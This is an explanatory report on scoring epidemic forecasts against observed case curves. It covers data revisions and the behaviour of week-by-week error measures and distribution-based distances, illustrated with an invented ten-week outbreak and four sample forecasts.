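# Measuring how far a forecast epidemic curve lies from the observed one

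## Epidemic curves, forecasts and distances

An epidemic curve is a graph of the number of new cases of a disease in each day or week of an outbreak. In a training transcript, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention explains that the count usually means new cases known to the health department, though some curves show hospital admissions or deaths. Cases can be plotted by the date people fell ill or the date their illness was reported. A curve by date of report runs later than a curve by date of illness for the same outbreak, so a forecast needs to be compared with data that use the same type of date.

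An epidemic forecast predicts how the epidemic curve will continue. Once the outbreak is over, the forecast curve can be compared with the observed one. A forecast may get the size of the peak right but the week wrong, or get the week right but predict half the cases. There is no settled formula for combining such errors into a single number. Tabataba, Chakraborty and colleagues (2017), in *A framework for evaluating epidemic forecasts*, called defining a good distance between the two curves "still a challenge".

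### Forecast dates and horizons

Forecasters work from surveillance data, the counts that health authorities collect and publish. Tabataba and colleagues write y(t) for the observed number of new cases in week t and x(t) for the forecast number. In week k, a forecaster has y(1) to y(k) and predicts x(k+1) to x(k+w), where the horizon w is the number of weeks forecast. A small w gives a short-term forecast, and w = T − k gives a forecast for the rest of a season that lasts T weeks.

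Real calendars are fussier. FluSight is an influenza forecasting exercise that the CDC has run since 2013, with one season's break; *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes how dozens of research teams have sent in forecasts, typically once a week from October to May. For 2025–26 the rules in the CDC's *FluSight forecast hub* set a Wednesday deadline and count horizons from a "reference date", the Saturday of the same week. The week that a forecast refers to ends on the reference date plus the horizon times seven days. So for forecasts due on Wednesday 8 April 2026, the newest data ran to 4 April, the reference date was 11 April, and a horizon of 2 meant the week ending 25 April. (For that week, the CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of April 8, 2026* (2026) gave a combined forecast of 230 to 4,100 admissions nationally, which is a fair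 indication of how uncertain even a short horizon can be.)

Hubverse's software documentation for such exercises, *Defining modeling tasks*, also distinguishes the origin date, the starting point for counting horizons, from the forecast date, usually the day someone runs the model. Confusing the two can shift a forecast along the time axis, and a distance measure will then include a timing error that the forecaster didn't make.

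Forecasting the next few weeks and forecasting the rest of the season are different tasks, and FluSight has long separated them. In 2015–16, according to the CDC's *Forecast Targets*, teams predicted influenza activity one to four weeks ahead and, separately, the season's start week, peak week and peak intensity. The current rules still include optional targets for peak week and peak height. A three-week forecast may not contain a peak. Tabataba and colleagues generated rest-of-season forecasts for this reason, since most of the features that interest epidemiologists exist only on a complete curve.

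Errors in predicted counts and in predicted peak timing also tend to be measured in different units, the first as a percentage and the second in weeks. For influenza in Hong Kong, the best method in *Improving influenza forecast in the tropics and subtropics* came within 25% of the observed value about half the time at one and two weeks ahead. It predicted the peak to within one week in 78% of cases when forecasting one week ahead and in 57% when forecasting four weeks ahead. The data don't determine what percentage error in the count is equivalent to a one-week error in the peak.

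All this applies to point forecasts, which give one number per week, and to probabilistic forecasts, which give a range of possible numbers and their probabilities.

### The observed curve is an estimate too

The observed curve can change after it is published, sometimes a lot, because authorities publish counts before all the reports have arrived. The measured distance between a forecast and the observed curve can therefore change too.

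According to the CDC's *How to Read an Epi Curve*, the delay for food poisoning outbreaks is several weeks, and the full shape of the curve is clear only after the outbreak is over. Some onset dates are also estimates. When investigators cannot interview a patient with *Salmonella*, they usually assume the illness began three days before a doctor took the sample.

The German COVID-19 hospital figures are a well-documented case. Germany counted each hospitalised patient under the date a health authority registered the positive test, so the total delay included the time from registration to admission and from admission to report. Wolffram (2025), in *Collaborative Disease Forecasting in Real-Time*, found that the figure for a given day was only 50–60% complete on that day and about 85% complete two weeks later. Even after 70 days, corrections of more than 3% were still to come. Completeness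 also varied by state, with same-day figures above 75% of the final value in Bremen and below 50% in Saxony and Hamburg.

*Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) compares countries and shows that counts of influenza-like illness settle quickly in some and slowly in others. Data streams also differ within a single country. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), one data stream changed repeatedly over the study, while the influenza and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) counts for any single date changed at most once.

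Revised counts usually go up, a process epidemiologists call backfill, but they occasionally fall. In January 2022, for example, Bremen removed a batch of hospitalisations from its record, presumably because the first reports were faulty. Percentages, such as the share of insurance claims that are for COVID-19, can move in either direction, as *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* points out.

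Backfill can make the newest stretch of a growing epidemic look like a decline. *Forecasting COVID-19 activity in Australia to support pandemic response* describes a forecast of 8 July 2020 that followed an apparent fall in cases over the last days of June. The modellers had already corrected for late reports, but the forecast's central range was narrow and pointed downwards, and every later daily count was above it.

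Such revisions can change which of two forecasts is closer to the observed count. Suppose that a week's first published count is 55 and its final count is 100, roughly the German proportions. If one forecaster predicted 60 and another predicted 90, their errors are 5 and 35 against the first count, but 40 and 10 against the final count.

Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*, compared eight models that produced nowcasts, which are estimates of what a recent, incomplete count will eventually become. They had chosen the data version of 8 August 2022 in advance as the truth, and a model called ILM scored best against it at the national level. Against later versions, nearly every other model scored worse because those models tended to predict too few late additions, and ILM's lead grew. The team then redefined the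 truth to count only reports that arrived within 40 days of each date. The average of all the models clearly led under this definition, though the comparison is not perfectly clean because the team also replaced ILM with a version tuned to 42 days. In hindsight, Wolffram and colleagues thought the 40-day rule might have been the better target because it gives every date the same time to accumulate reports. Under the fixed data version, the first day of the study had 259 days and the last had 100. *On the assessment of the ability of measurements, nowcasts, and forecasts* later judged the same nowcasts against another version, from February 2024.

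The usual remedy is to score every forecast against one chosen version of the data. Earlier FluSight rules, in the CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, used the data as they stood in week 28 of the year. This makes the contest fair, but the week 28 data may still be inaccurate.

Revisions cause a second problem when researchers test a new method on an old season and feed it the final data, which nobody had at the time. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, re-examined a Google forecasting system whose developers had reported an average error score 11% lower than that of the CDC's combined COVID-19 forecast. They sorted the forecasts by how much the last available count had later changed. The two were level where it had changed by 1% or less, but the Google system's score was 31% lower than the CDC's where it had changed by more than 25%.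 Bracher and Funk conclude that nearly all of the advantage came from the revisions, and this pattern is hard to explain otherwise. Their finding doesn't show that the system was poor, and a later version came top for all three diseases it forecast when it competed in real time in 2025–26.

Daily counts also tend to fall at weekends, because offices report less then. *Identification and attribution of weekly periodic biases in global epidemiological time series* finds this dip in COVID-19 deaths in most countries. In Israel it falls on Friday and Saturday, the weekend there. *Critical Periods, Critical Time Points and Day-of-the-Week Effects in COVID-19 Surveillance Data* reports that in one Massachusetts county, the number of tests reported on weekdays was about 2.0 to 2.3 times the Sunday number. A smooth forecast would therefore have an error every Sunday even if it followed the epidemic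 correctly. Using weekly totals removes most of this error, although in Germany the completeness of the newest seven-day total still depended on the day of the week.

Smoothing is the other common remedy, but it changes the distance being measured. If three successive weekly counts are 50, 100 and 50, a three-week average lowers the peak from 100 to 67, and a forecast that peaked at 50 appears to be 17 short instead of 50. An average over the past seven days also lags the daily data by about three days. *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (2025) avoids relying on a single smoother by applying several strengths of smoothing and accepting a trend only where all the versions agree. That works for a yes-or-no question such as whether cases are rising, but calculating a distance requires a number for each week, so somebody has to pick a version.

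### Distance measures and metrics

A distance measure is a function that takes two curves and returns a number, larger the more the curves differ. "Dissimilarity" means the same. Mathematicians reserve the word metric for a distance measure d that satisfies three conditions for all curves x, y and z:

- d(x, y) is never negative, and it is zero exactly when x and y are identical.
- d(x, y) = d(y, x), which is symmetry.
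- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality: a detour through a third curve is never shorter than the direct route.

Many sensible measures fail one of these conditions. The number of weeks between peaks is zero for any two curves that peak in the same week, even if one is twice as high. Percentage error is not symmetric, since forecasting 50 cases when 100 occur is an error of 50%, while forecasting 100 when 50 occur is an error of 100%. Squared difference breaks the triangle inequality, because it is 400 between 0 and 20, but the squared differences from 0 to 10 and from 10 to 20 add up to only 200.

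Symmetry probably doesn't matter much for forecasts, because a forecast and an observation play different roles. The triangle inequality is more useful, because published data get revised. Let y be the first published curve and y′ the revised one. For any metric d, the revision can change a forecast's distance from the data by at most d(y, y′). If one forecast leads another by more than twice that amount, the revision cannot reverse their order. In the example of 60 against 90, the revision changed the count by 45 and the lead was only 30, far less than twice the revision, so a reversal was possible.

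People use distance measures on epidemic curves for at least three purposes, and a good measure for one can be bad for another. The first is scoring, which compares a finished forecast with the data that came in afterwards. The second is fitting, in which a modeller adjusts a model until its curve resembles the data so far. Predictive Science, for instance, fits a model of susceptible, infectious, recovered and hospitalised people to daily influenza admissions, and makes its forecasts from the fitted versions. Fitting involves a search through possible model settings, so it helps if small changes in the settings produce small changes in the distance. The third is finding past outbreaks that resemble the present one, in the hope that it will continue as they did. For this purpose it may be right to ignore the calendar, because a season that started a month earlier can still be an excellent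 guide. In scoring, however, an error of a month matters to anyone who relied on the forecast dates. The rest of this report deals only with scoring.

### One outbreak and four forecasts

A small invented outbreak illustrates the differences. It lasts ten weeks and peaks sharply at 100 cases in week 4. Four forecasters each predict all ten weeks before the outbreak begins, and the observed counts are final.

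| Curve | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 290 |
| Late | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 290 |
| Very late | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 290 |
| Half-height | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 145 |
| Flat | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 290 |

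The late forecast has the right shape and height but runs two weeks behind the observed curve. The very late forecast is the same curve running four weeks behind. The half-height forecast rises and falls in the correct weeks but has half the observed cases in each. The flat forecast spreads the correct total of 290 cases evenly over the ten weeks, so it has no peak.

Which of the four forecasts is best depends on the measure. A hospital that planned by the half-height forecast would have been ready in the right week, but with half the beds it needed. With the late forecast, it would have had enough beds, but only two weeks after the worst was over. Someone ordering tests for the whole season could have used the flat forecast and ordered exactly the right number. Most people would rank the late forecast above the very late one, and many would rank the flat one last, but several respectable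 measures produce rankings that conflict with one or both of those judgements.

There are five main approaches to measuring the distance between a forecast epidemic curve and the observed one. The simplest adds up the discrepancies between the forecast and observed counts for each week. Another treats the curve as a distribution of cases over time and measures how far in time the forecast cases would have to move to match the observed ones. A third stretches or squeezes the time axis until the curves match as well as possible, and counts only the mismatch that remains. Many epidemiologists prefer to compare only a few features that matter for decisions, such as the peak week, the peak height and the total number of cases. When forecasters state probabilities, a score can reward them for having assigned high probability to what happened.

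## Comparing the curves week by week

Most forecasters measure distance by taking the difference between the forecast and the observed count for each week, then averaging the differences in some way. This is called a lock-step measure.

Comparing the curves week by week has practical advantages. The calculation fits in one line of a spreadsheet, and the result is usually in cases per week, which a hospital manager can read without training. The method also needs no tuning, whereas a measure that stretches the time axis needs a limit on the stretching, and a comparison of onset weeks needs a definition of onset. Either choice can change which forecast ranks best. Weekly errors can also be calculated for every forecast, including a three-week one that contains no peak.

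Probably the best argument for comparing the curves week by week is that people use forecasts to plan for particular weeks. They use a forecast for the week ending 25 April to decide how many nurses to put on the rota that week. If the forecast curve has the right shape but runs two weeks early, its numbers are wrong in most of the weeks that mattered. A week-by-week measure counts all of those errors, however similar the shapes are.

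### Seven measures and four forecasts

As before, x(t) is the forecast for week t and y(t) is the observed count. The error in week t is e(t) = x(t) − y(t), n is the number of weeks, and Σ is a sum over those weeks.

- Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/n) Σ |e(t)|. This is the average miss, ignoring its direction.
- Root mean squared error: RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ e(t)²]. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, and the root brings the result back to cases.
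- Largest error: the biggest value of |e(t)| in any week.
- Mean absolute percentage error: MAPE = (100%/n) Σ |e(t)| / y(t). Each miss becomes a percentage of that week's observed count before the averaging.
- Symmetric MAPE = (100%/n) Σ 2|e(t)| / (x(t) + y(t)). Here the divisor is the average of the forecast and the observed count, so swapping the two makes no difference. It can't exceed 200%.
- Mean absolute scaled error: MASE = MAE / q, where q is the average absolute change from one week to the next in the data from before the forecast. In other words, q is the average error of someone who had always predicted last week's count again.
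- Pearson correlation: r = Σ (x(t) − x̄)(y(t) − ȳ) / √[Σ (x(t) − x̄)² · Σ (y(t) − ȳ)²], where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two curves. It runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means that the curves rise and fall together.

The late forecast shows how the arithmetic goes. It misses by 0, 10, 40, 80, 0, 80, 40, 10, 0 and 0 cases, which add up to 260, so its MAE is 26. The squares of those misses add up to 16,200. Their average is 1,620, and the square root of that is 40.2. The other results follow in the same way:

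| Measure | Half-height | Flat | Late | Very late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE (cases) | 14.5 | 22.6 | 26 | 36 |
| RMSE (cases) | 20.2 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 47.7 |
| Largest error (cases) | 50 | 71 | 80 | 90 |
| MAPE | 50% | 119.5% | 111% | 210% |
| Symmetric MAPE | 66.7% | 77.7% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| MASE | 0.73 | 1.13 | 1.30 | 1.80 |
| Correlation | 1 | undefined | −0.03 | −0.44 |

(The example has no earlier data, so for MASE the table uses the average weekly change of the observed curve itself, which is 20 cases.)

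MAE, RMSE and the largest error all give the same ranking, from best to worst: half-height, flat, late, very late. The flat forecast, which contains no epidemic, therefore scores better than the late forecast, which has exactly the right curve two weeks late. The late forecast is 80 cases too low in week 4 and 80 too high in week 6, and these two weeks account for 160 of the 260 cases in its total absolute error. The mistimed peak is thus counted twice. Forecasters call this the double penalty and disagree about whether it is fair.

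MAPE reverses the order of the flat and late forecasts. The flat forecast is 19 cases too high in each of the five weeks when only 10 people fell ill. Each of those misses is an error of 190%, and together they account for about four-fifths of the flat forecast's total. The late forecast has errors of 400% in weeks 6 and 7 but is exactly right in four other weeks. By symmetric MAPE, the late forecast ties with the half-height one. The rankings change between the rows of the table because the measures differ in how heavily they count a miss of 19 cases in a quiet week relative to a miss of 71 at the peak.

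MAE, RMSE and the largest error are metrics in the strict sense. Symmetric MAPE is also a metric for case counts, if a week with zero forecast and zero observed cases has zero error. The limit on how much a data revision can change a forecast's distance therefore holds for these four measures, but not for MAPE.

### Large errors

RMSE depends far more on the worst weeks than MAE does. In the half-height forecast, the peak week accounts for about a third of the total absolute error but 61% of the total squared error. Measuring only the largest error ignores every other week. Some forecasters want this emphasis on large errors. *Auditable Context-Aware HFMD Forecasting with Structured LLM Agents* (2025), on hand, foot and mouth disease, reports MAE to show the typical miss and RMSE to show large misses around epidemic peaks.

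RMSE's emphasis on large errors is less useful when the large error comes from the data. Suppose that a health authority finds 200 old cases and enters them all in week 9, raising that week's observed count to 210. The RMSE of the half-height forecast jumps from 20.2 to 67.9, and that of the late forecast from 40.2 to 75.0. The late forecast's RMSE was twice as high as the half-height forecast's but is now only 10% higher, because the error from one clerical event outweighs nine weeks of real differences. MAE is affected less, with the late forecast's going from 79% higher than the half-height forecast's to 33% higher. MAPE barely changes, rising from 50% to 54.8% for the half-height forecast, because a forecast below the observed count can be at most 100% wrong.

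The best point forecast for an uncertain forecaster also depends on which of the two measures is used. If a forecaster thinks next week's count will be 50, 60 or 190, each with a chance of one in three, reporting the median, 60, gives the lowest expected MAE, while reporting the mean, 100, gives the lowest expected squared error. Epidemic forecasts are often lopsided in this way, because cases can double but can't fall below zero. So a point forecast that scores well on one measure may score poorly on the other, even though the forecaster's beliefs are the same.

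Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *IDOBE*, built a benchmark of 10,799 past outbreaks of 13 diseases and tested 11 forecasting methods on it. They used the median of each method's forecast as its point forecast and scored it by squared error and MAPE. Using the median is common and convenient, but squared error favours the mean.

### Weeks with no cases

Many places record no influenza cases for weeks in the off season. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each week's error by the observed count, so these weeks require division by zero. The result is infinite if the forecast was one case and undefined if the forecast was zero, and a single such week makes the average for the whole season unusable. A very small count can also distort the average, but without triggering an error message.

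Hyndman and Koehler (2006) introduced MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* and made this central to their case for it. They applied four simple forecasting methods to three ordinary series: a set from a forecasting competition, monthly returns on Disney shares and monthly sales of a lubricant. Of the measures they compared, only MASE gave usable numbers for all three. Others failed because the data contained zeros or because two successive observations were the same. MASE fails only if all earlier observations are identical, since q is then zero.

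MAE and RMSE also work when observed counts are zero, but people who want a number without units need another measure. One option is to add a tiny constant to each observed count before dividing, but with a constant of 0.00000001, a forecast of one case in a week with none has an error of ten billion per cent. *A Climate-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Generalizable Epidemic Forecasting* (2025), on the respiratory virus RSV, uses a better method: it adds up the absolute errors over the whole period and divides by the total number of cases. For the flat forecast, this gives 226/290, or 78%, instead of a MAPE of 119.5%, because the quiet weeks no longer dominate.

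Symmetric MAPE is never infinite, but in a week with no cases every forecast above zero has an error of exactly 200%, whether it was a hundredth of a case or a thousand cases. *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 15 forecasting models on 40 collections of disease data. In one of these, weekly Zika counts from Mexico, three-quarters of the entries are zero. For forecasts up to four weeks ahead on these data, a model called Chronos-2 had the lowest MAE of all 15 models, 0.12 cases, but also the highest symmetric MAPE, 197.5%. An MAE of 0.12 cases is about as good as anybody could want, so symmetric MAPE is close to useless here.

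### When dividing by something changes the ranking

An MAE of 26 is very poor for a village but excellent for a country. To make errors comparable, researchers divide them by a measure of the epidemic's size or variability. Each choice of divisor has its own named measure, but many of these measures rank forecasts the same way.

Dividing the MAE of every forecast for an outbreak by the same positive number does not change how the forecasts rank. MASE divides MAE by the average weekly change in the observed counts, so on a single series it ranks forecasts exactly as MAE does. In the table, each MASE is the MAE divided by 20. Total error divided by total cases also gives the same ranking, because it equals MAE divided by the average observed count.

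The same holds for squared errors. *Assessing the informative value of macroeconomic indicators for public health forecasting* (2026) divides RMSE by the observed mean. Normalised mean squared error usually means the average squared error divided by the variance of the observed curve. It ranks forecasts as RMSE does, because squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order. For the four forecasts it is 0.52, 1.00, 2.05 and 2.89. The flat forecast gets exactly 1 because it equals the observed mean in every week. The coefficient of determination, R², is one minus this ratio, so it carries the same information, with high values for good forecasts. For one outbreak, MAE, MASE, RMSE, normalised squared error and R² therefore give only two different rankings.

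MAPE divides each week's error by that week's observed value, so it doesn't belong to either group. The divisor in symmetric MAPE also depends on the forecast.

Dividing each place's errors by its own constant can change how models rank when their errors are averaged over several places. Suppose model A has an MAE of 100 cases in a big state and 10 in a small one, while model B has 110 and 5. Their averages are 55 and 57.5, so A ranks first. If weekly counts typically change by 200 in the big state and by 10 in the small one, A's scaled errors are 0.5 and 1.0, which average 0.75, and B's are 0.55 and 0.5, which average 0.525. B is now better. The big state's errors dominate the raw average, whereas scaling first gives both states a similar influence. Planners of a national stockpile might care about the total number of cases, and a federation of state health departments might prefer the scaled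 version.

For dengue in Brazil, Panja and colleagues calculated every measure separately for each of 27 series and then averaged the results. In forecasts up to six months ahead, Chronos-2 had the third-lowest MAE of the 15 models, at 818 cases a month, compared with 1,325 for a naive method that repeats the last value. By MASE, Chronos-2 came eighth with 1.61, behind the naive method with 1.48. MAE and MASE rank the two methods the same way on any one series, so the reversal comes from how much weight each series gets in the average.

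A weakness of scaled errors is that q can be very small. If a district had almost no dengue before the forecast began, a moderate error produces a very large MASE. In short-term forecasts of weekly dengue counts in Taiwan, the neural network N-BEATS had an average MASE of 4,175, compared with 0.15 for the model TimesFM. Their MAEs were 344 and 3, so the MAE of N-BEATS was about 115 times as large, but its MASE was more than 27,000 times as large. Panja and colleagues left out MASE for Canadian and Chilean COVID-19 at the longer horizons because the values were unstable. They attribute this to zeros in the test period, which is slightly puzzling because their formula takes q from the training period.

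Averaging ratios also has a subtler problem. A method that halves the naive error in one place and doubles it in another has scaled errors of 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25. This makes it look 25% worse than the naive method, although it was better in one place and worse in the other by the same factor. The geometric mean (the square root of 0.5 × 2) is 1, which seems fairer.

People also tend to read too much into whether a MASE is below 1. Hyndman and Koehler explain a value of 2 as errors about twice as large as the naive method's one-step errors in the earlier data. A forecast twelve weeks ahead is therefore compared with one-week forecasts, which are much easier, so a MASE of 2 could be respectable. The comparison can also be too lenient. In daily COVID-19 data from the Czech Republic, from March 2020 to May 2024, Chronos-2 had a short-term MASE of 0.008. Presumably the enormous waves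 of the earlier years made q large, while the test week fell in a calm period that was easy to forecast.

A more direct comparison divides a model's MAE by the MAE of a naive method on the same weeks. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) does this for infectious disease forecasts, using a naive method that carries the latest observation forward. It reports a ratio of 0.87 for the median model, which means 13% less error than the naive method. On a single series, this ratio again divides MAE by a constant, so it doesn't change how the models rank, but it does show whether the best model beat the naive method.

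Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, adds a statistical argument for MASE. The standard Diebold-Mariano test assesses whether two forecasters' average errors differ by more than chance would explain. MASE meets the test's conditions, and Franses uses simulations to illustrate how various other criteria fail to meet them. When there is only one series, the argument supports plain MAE equally well. The test divides the average difference by its standard error, so the constant by which MASE scales the errors cancels out.

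### Correlation is a different kind of measure

Correlation measures how well the patterns of the two curves match, regardless of their size. The half-height forecast missed half the cases but has a correlation of 1, the best possible value. So would a forecast of ten times the observed count every week, or one that was correct apart from 5,000 extra cases a week, though a hospital couldn't safely use any of the three. Converting correlation to a distance, such as 1 − r, doesn't help, because the half-height forecast is then at distance zero from the observed curve.

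The correlation is undefined for the flat forecast, because a curve that never varies makes the denominator zero. This is an awkward gap, because the flat forecast is the one most people would want to score badly on a measure of shape. The late forecast has a correlation of −0.03, about what two unrelated curves would have, even though its shape is perfect. So correlation measures shape only when the timing is already right. Outliers also affect it strongly, because it is calculated from squares and products.

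A high correlation can also be easy to get. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026), a study of forecasts of the S&P 500 share index, points out that when each value is close to the last, any model that predicts something near the last value will often have a correlation above 0.99. Stock indices are an extreme case. In the ten-week outbreak, repeating last week's count each week would give a correlation of only 0.53, because the curve rises and falls so steeply. Daily case counts in a slow epidemic lie somewhere in between, and a high correlation there may mean very little.

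### What forecasters use, and how much it matters

Recent epidemic studies mostly report MAE with one or two other error measures. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses MAE and RMSE for point forecasts and separate scores for the forecast probabilities, and compares all results with a baseline that repeats the last known value. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) uses MAE and mean squared error, along with a score for probabilities.

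Percentage errors remain popular where counts vary a lot. *Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data* (2026) predicts cases in Cyprus and makes MAPE its main measure, so that periods with very different case levels become comparable. It gives MAE as well. Adiga and colleagues wanted measures that don't depend on scale, as their outbreaks include both case counts and percentages of doctor visits, and they chose MAPE and normalised squared error. (Percentage errors have a bias towards low forecasts, which is a separate argument against them.)

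Baselines deserve more attention than they usually get, because a low error doesn't show that a model is useful. In the S&P 500 study, a model had an RMSE of about 55 index points, which was statistically no better than repeating the last value. Scoring it against smoothed data and reporting only the best of several runs could have lowered the reported RMSE to about 34. Without a baseline, readers would not have seen that the model had learned nothing useful. Epidemic forecasters who smooth their counts and try many settings can also report misleadingly low errors.

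The largest count of how often the choice of measure changes which model comes out best is from outside epidemiology. *QuitoBench* (2026), a benchmark for general time series, compared models by MAE and by mean squared error in 232,200 tests. The overall rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.733 and the same model on top, but the same model scored best on both measures in only 54.4% of individual tests. A health department choosing a model for one disease in one region is in a situation closer to an individual test than to the overall ranking.

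Adiga and colleagues found that exponential smoothing, an old statistical method that gives recent observations the most weight, had the lowest normalised squared error in forecasting epidemics over all four weekly horizons. It ranked seventh of 11 by MAPE. Its squared error was 1.3 and three other methods had 1.4, so its first place on that measure doesn't mean much.

Panja and colleagues provide the fullest comparison. Their 40 collections cover COVID-19, dengue, influenza, measles, tuberculosis and other diseases, and each contains 4 to 107 series of daily, weekly or monthly counts. They argue that many conventional measures can mislead, depending on the data, and that epidemic counts are particularly troublesome because their trends shift and they contain long runs of zeros. To get complementary views, they use MAE and RMSE, which depend on the scale of the data, together with MASE and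 symmetric MAPE, which don't.

They rank the 15 models on each collection and then average the ranks, so that 1 would be a perfect record. Average ranks are immune to freak values such as the MASE of 4,175, but as Hyndman and Koehler objected to the ranks in earlier competitions, they give no idea of the size of the errors. For five of the models, the short-term results were:

| Model | MAE | RMSE | MASE | Symmetric MAPE |
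|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 2.54 | 2.80 | 2.04 | 4.12 |
| TimesFM | 3.44 | 3.44 | 2.43 | 2.75 |
| KAN | 5.27 | 5.22 | 5.66 | 5.00 |
| N-HiTS | 7.05 | 7.02 | 9.37 | 7.25 |
| Random Forest | 8.39 | 8.07 | 6.04 | 4.88 |

Chronos-2 and TimesFM, large models pretrained on huge collections of time series, take the first two places by every measure. The rank of KAN, a type of neural network, also changes little between measures. Below these three, the order depends heavily on the measure. Random Forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, comes eighth of the 15 by MAE, seventh by RMSE, fourth by MASE and third by symmetric MAPE. N-HiTS, another neural network, is fourth by MAE and eleventh by MASE.

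MAE and RMSE hardly differ here, but both differ considerably from the scale-free measures. Since MAE and MASE must rank models the same way on any single series, every difference between their rankings comes from averaging over regions of different size. Random Forest probably does relatively well in places with few cases and badly in some with many. At the longest horizons, the disagreement extends to the top ranks, with Random Forest second by symmetric MAPE, ahead of Chronos-2, but seventh by MAE.

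## Treating the curve as a distribution of cases over time

To compare the timing of two epidemic curves separately from their size, analysts divide each week's count by that curve's total. The observed share for week t is p(t) = y(t) / Σ y(t), and the forecast share is q(t) = x(t) / Σ x(t). Each curve's shares add to 1, so they form a probability distribution. For example, p(t) is the probability that a randomly chosen observed case belongs to week t.

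In the ten-week outbreak, 100 of the 290 observed cases, or 34.5%, fall in week 4, the peak. The late forecast puts only 6.9% of its cases in that week, and the flat forecast puts 10%. The half-height forecast puts 50 of its 145 cases there, which is also 34.5%, and its shares match the observed ones in every other week too. Its only error is that its counts are half the observed ones, and dividing by the total removes that error.

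### A different distribution with the same name

Some researchers instead use "distribution" to mean how often small and large weekly counts occur, regardless of which week each count came from. The observed outbreak has five weeks with 10 cases, two with 20, two with 50 and one with 100. The late and very late forecasts contain the same counts in a different order, so any distance between distributions of weekly values is zero for both. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, is 0.5 for the half-height forecast and 0.7 for the flat one. The half-height forecast therefore ranks third, although it is the only one of the four that peaks in the right week.

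Morello, Castro and colleagues (2026) used distributions of this kind in *A Dataset of Dengue Hospitalizations in Brazil (1999–2021)*. Brazil's hospital records gave them monthly dengue figures, but they wanted weekly ones for training forecasting models. They tried splitting each month evenly, with and without random noise, and drawing a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the monthly values. They checked the results against real weekly counts from 2024 for 645 municipalities in the state of São Paulo. To do this, they smoothed each set of weekly values into a continuous density and compared the densities using the Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergences, which are explained below.

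The spline did best on average. But in the city of São Paulo, the noisy split had the lowest Kullback-Leibler divergence (0.009, against 0.032 for the spline) despite a higher mean absolute error (2,655 against 2,071). The noisy split had roughly the right mixture of weekly values, but more of them were in the wrong weeks. In about 80% of the municipalities, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test found no significant difference between the spline's values and the real ones, but the late forecast would also pass that test perfectly because the test ignores the order of the values.

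Ignoring the order of the weeks probably did little harm in the dengue comparison, because every method had to reproduce the monthly totals and so couldn't move an epidemic to the wrong season. Forecasts don't have this constraint. From here on, "distribution" means the share of cases in each week.

### Eight families of measures

*Comprehensive Survey on Distance/Similarity Measures between Probability Density Functions* (Cha, 2007) groups 45 measures into eight families by the form of their formulas. In the formulas here, p and q are the observed and forecast shares of cases for the same week, and each sum runs over the weeks.

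- Minkowski distances include the Euclidean distance, √Σ(p − q)², and the city block distance, Σ|p − q|.
- The L1 family rescales absolute differences. Sørensen distance is Σ|p − q| / Σ(p + q), and Canberra distance is Σ[|p − q| / (p + q)].
- The intersection family starts from the overlap of the two distributions, Σ min(p, q).
- The inner product family starts from Σpq. Jaccard distance is Σ(p − q)² / (Σp² + Σq² − Σpq).
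- The fidelity family starts from Σ√(pq). Hellinger distance is √[2Σ(√p − √q)²].
- The chi-squared family divides squared differences by the shares. Pearson's version is Σ[(p − q)² / q], and a symmetric one is Σ[(p − q)² / (p + q)].
- The entropy family comes from information theory. Kullback-Leibler divergence is Σ p ln(p/q). Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two: ½Σ p ln[2p/(p + q)] + ½Σ q ln[2q/(p + q)].
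- Combinations mix ideas from the other families. One is the average of the city block distance and the largest single difference.

Several of these measures are equivalent. When the shares add up to 1, Sørensen distance and one minus the intersection both equal half the city block distance. On raw counts, city block distance is the mean absolute error times the number of weeks, and Canberra distance differs from symmetric MAPE only by a constant factor.

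The names are also ambiguous. Cha uses both "Jaccard" and "Tanimoto" for two formulas, the Jaccard formula above and Σ|p − q| / Σ max(p, q). On raw counts, the half-height forecast scores 0.33 by the first and 0.50 by the second, so a study that reports a Jaccard distance needs to include the formula.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the late forecast shows how an entropy measure works. In weeks 3 and 4 the observed share was five times the forecast share, and ln 5 is 1.61. Those two weeks held 51.7% of the observed cases, so they contribute 0.83. Week 2 adds 0.05. In weeks 6 to 8 the forecast share was too high, which makes the logarithm negative and takes off 0.19. The result is 0.69. The other results are:

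| Measure | Half-height | Flat | Late | Very late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City block | 0 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.24 |
| Hellinger | 0 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| Chi-squared (symmetric) | 0 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
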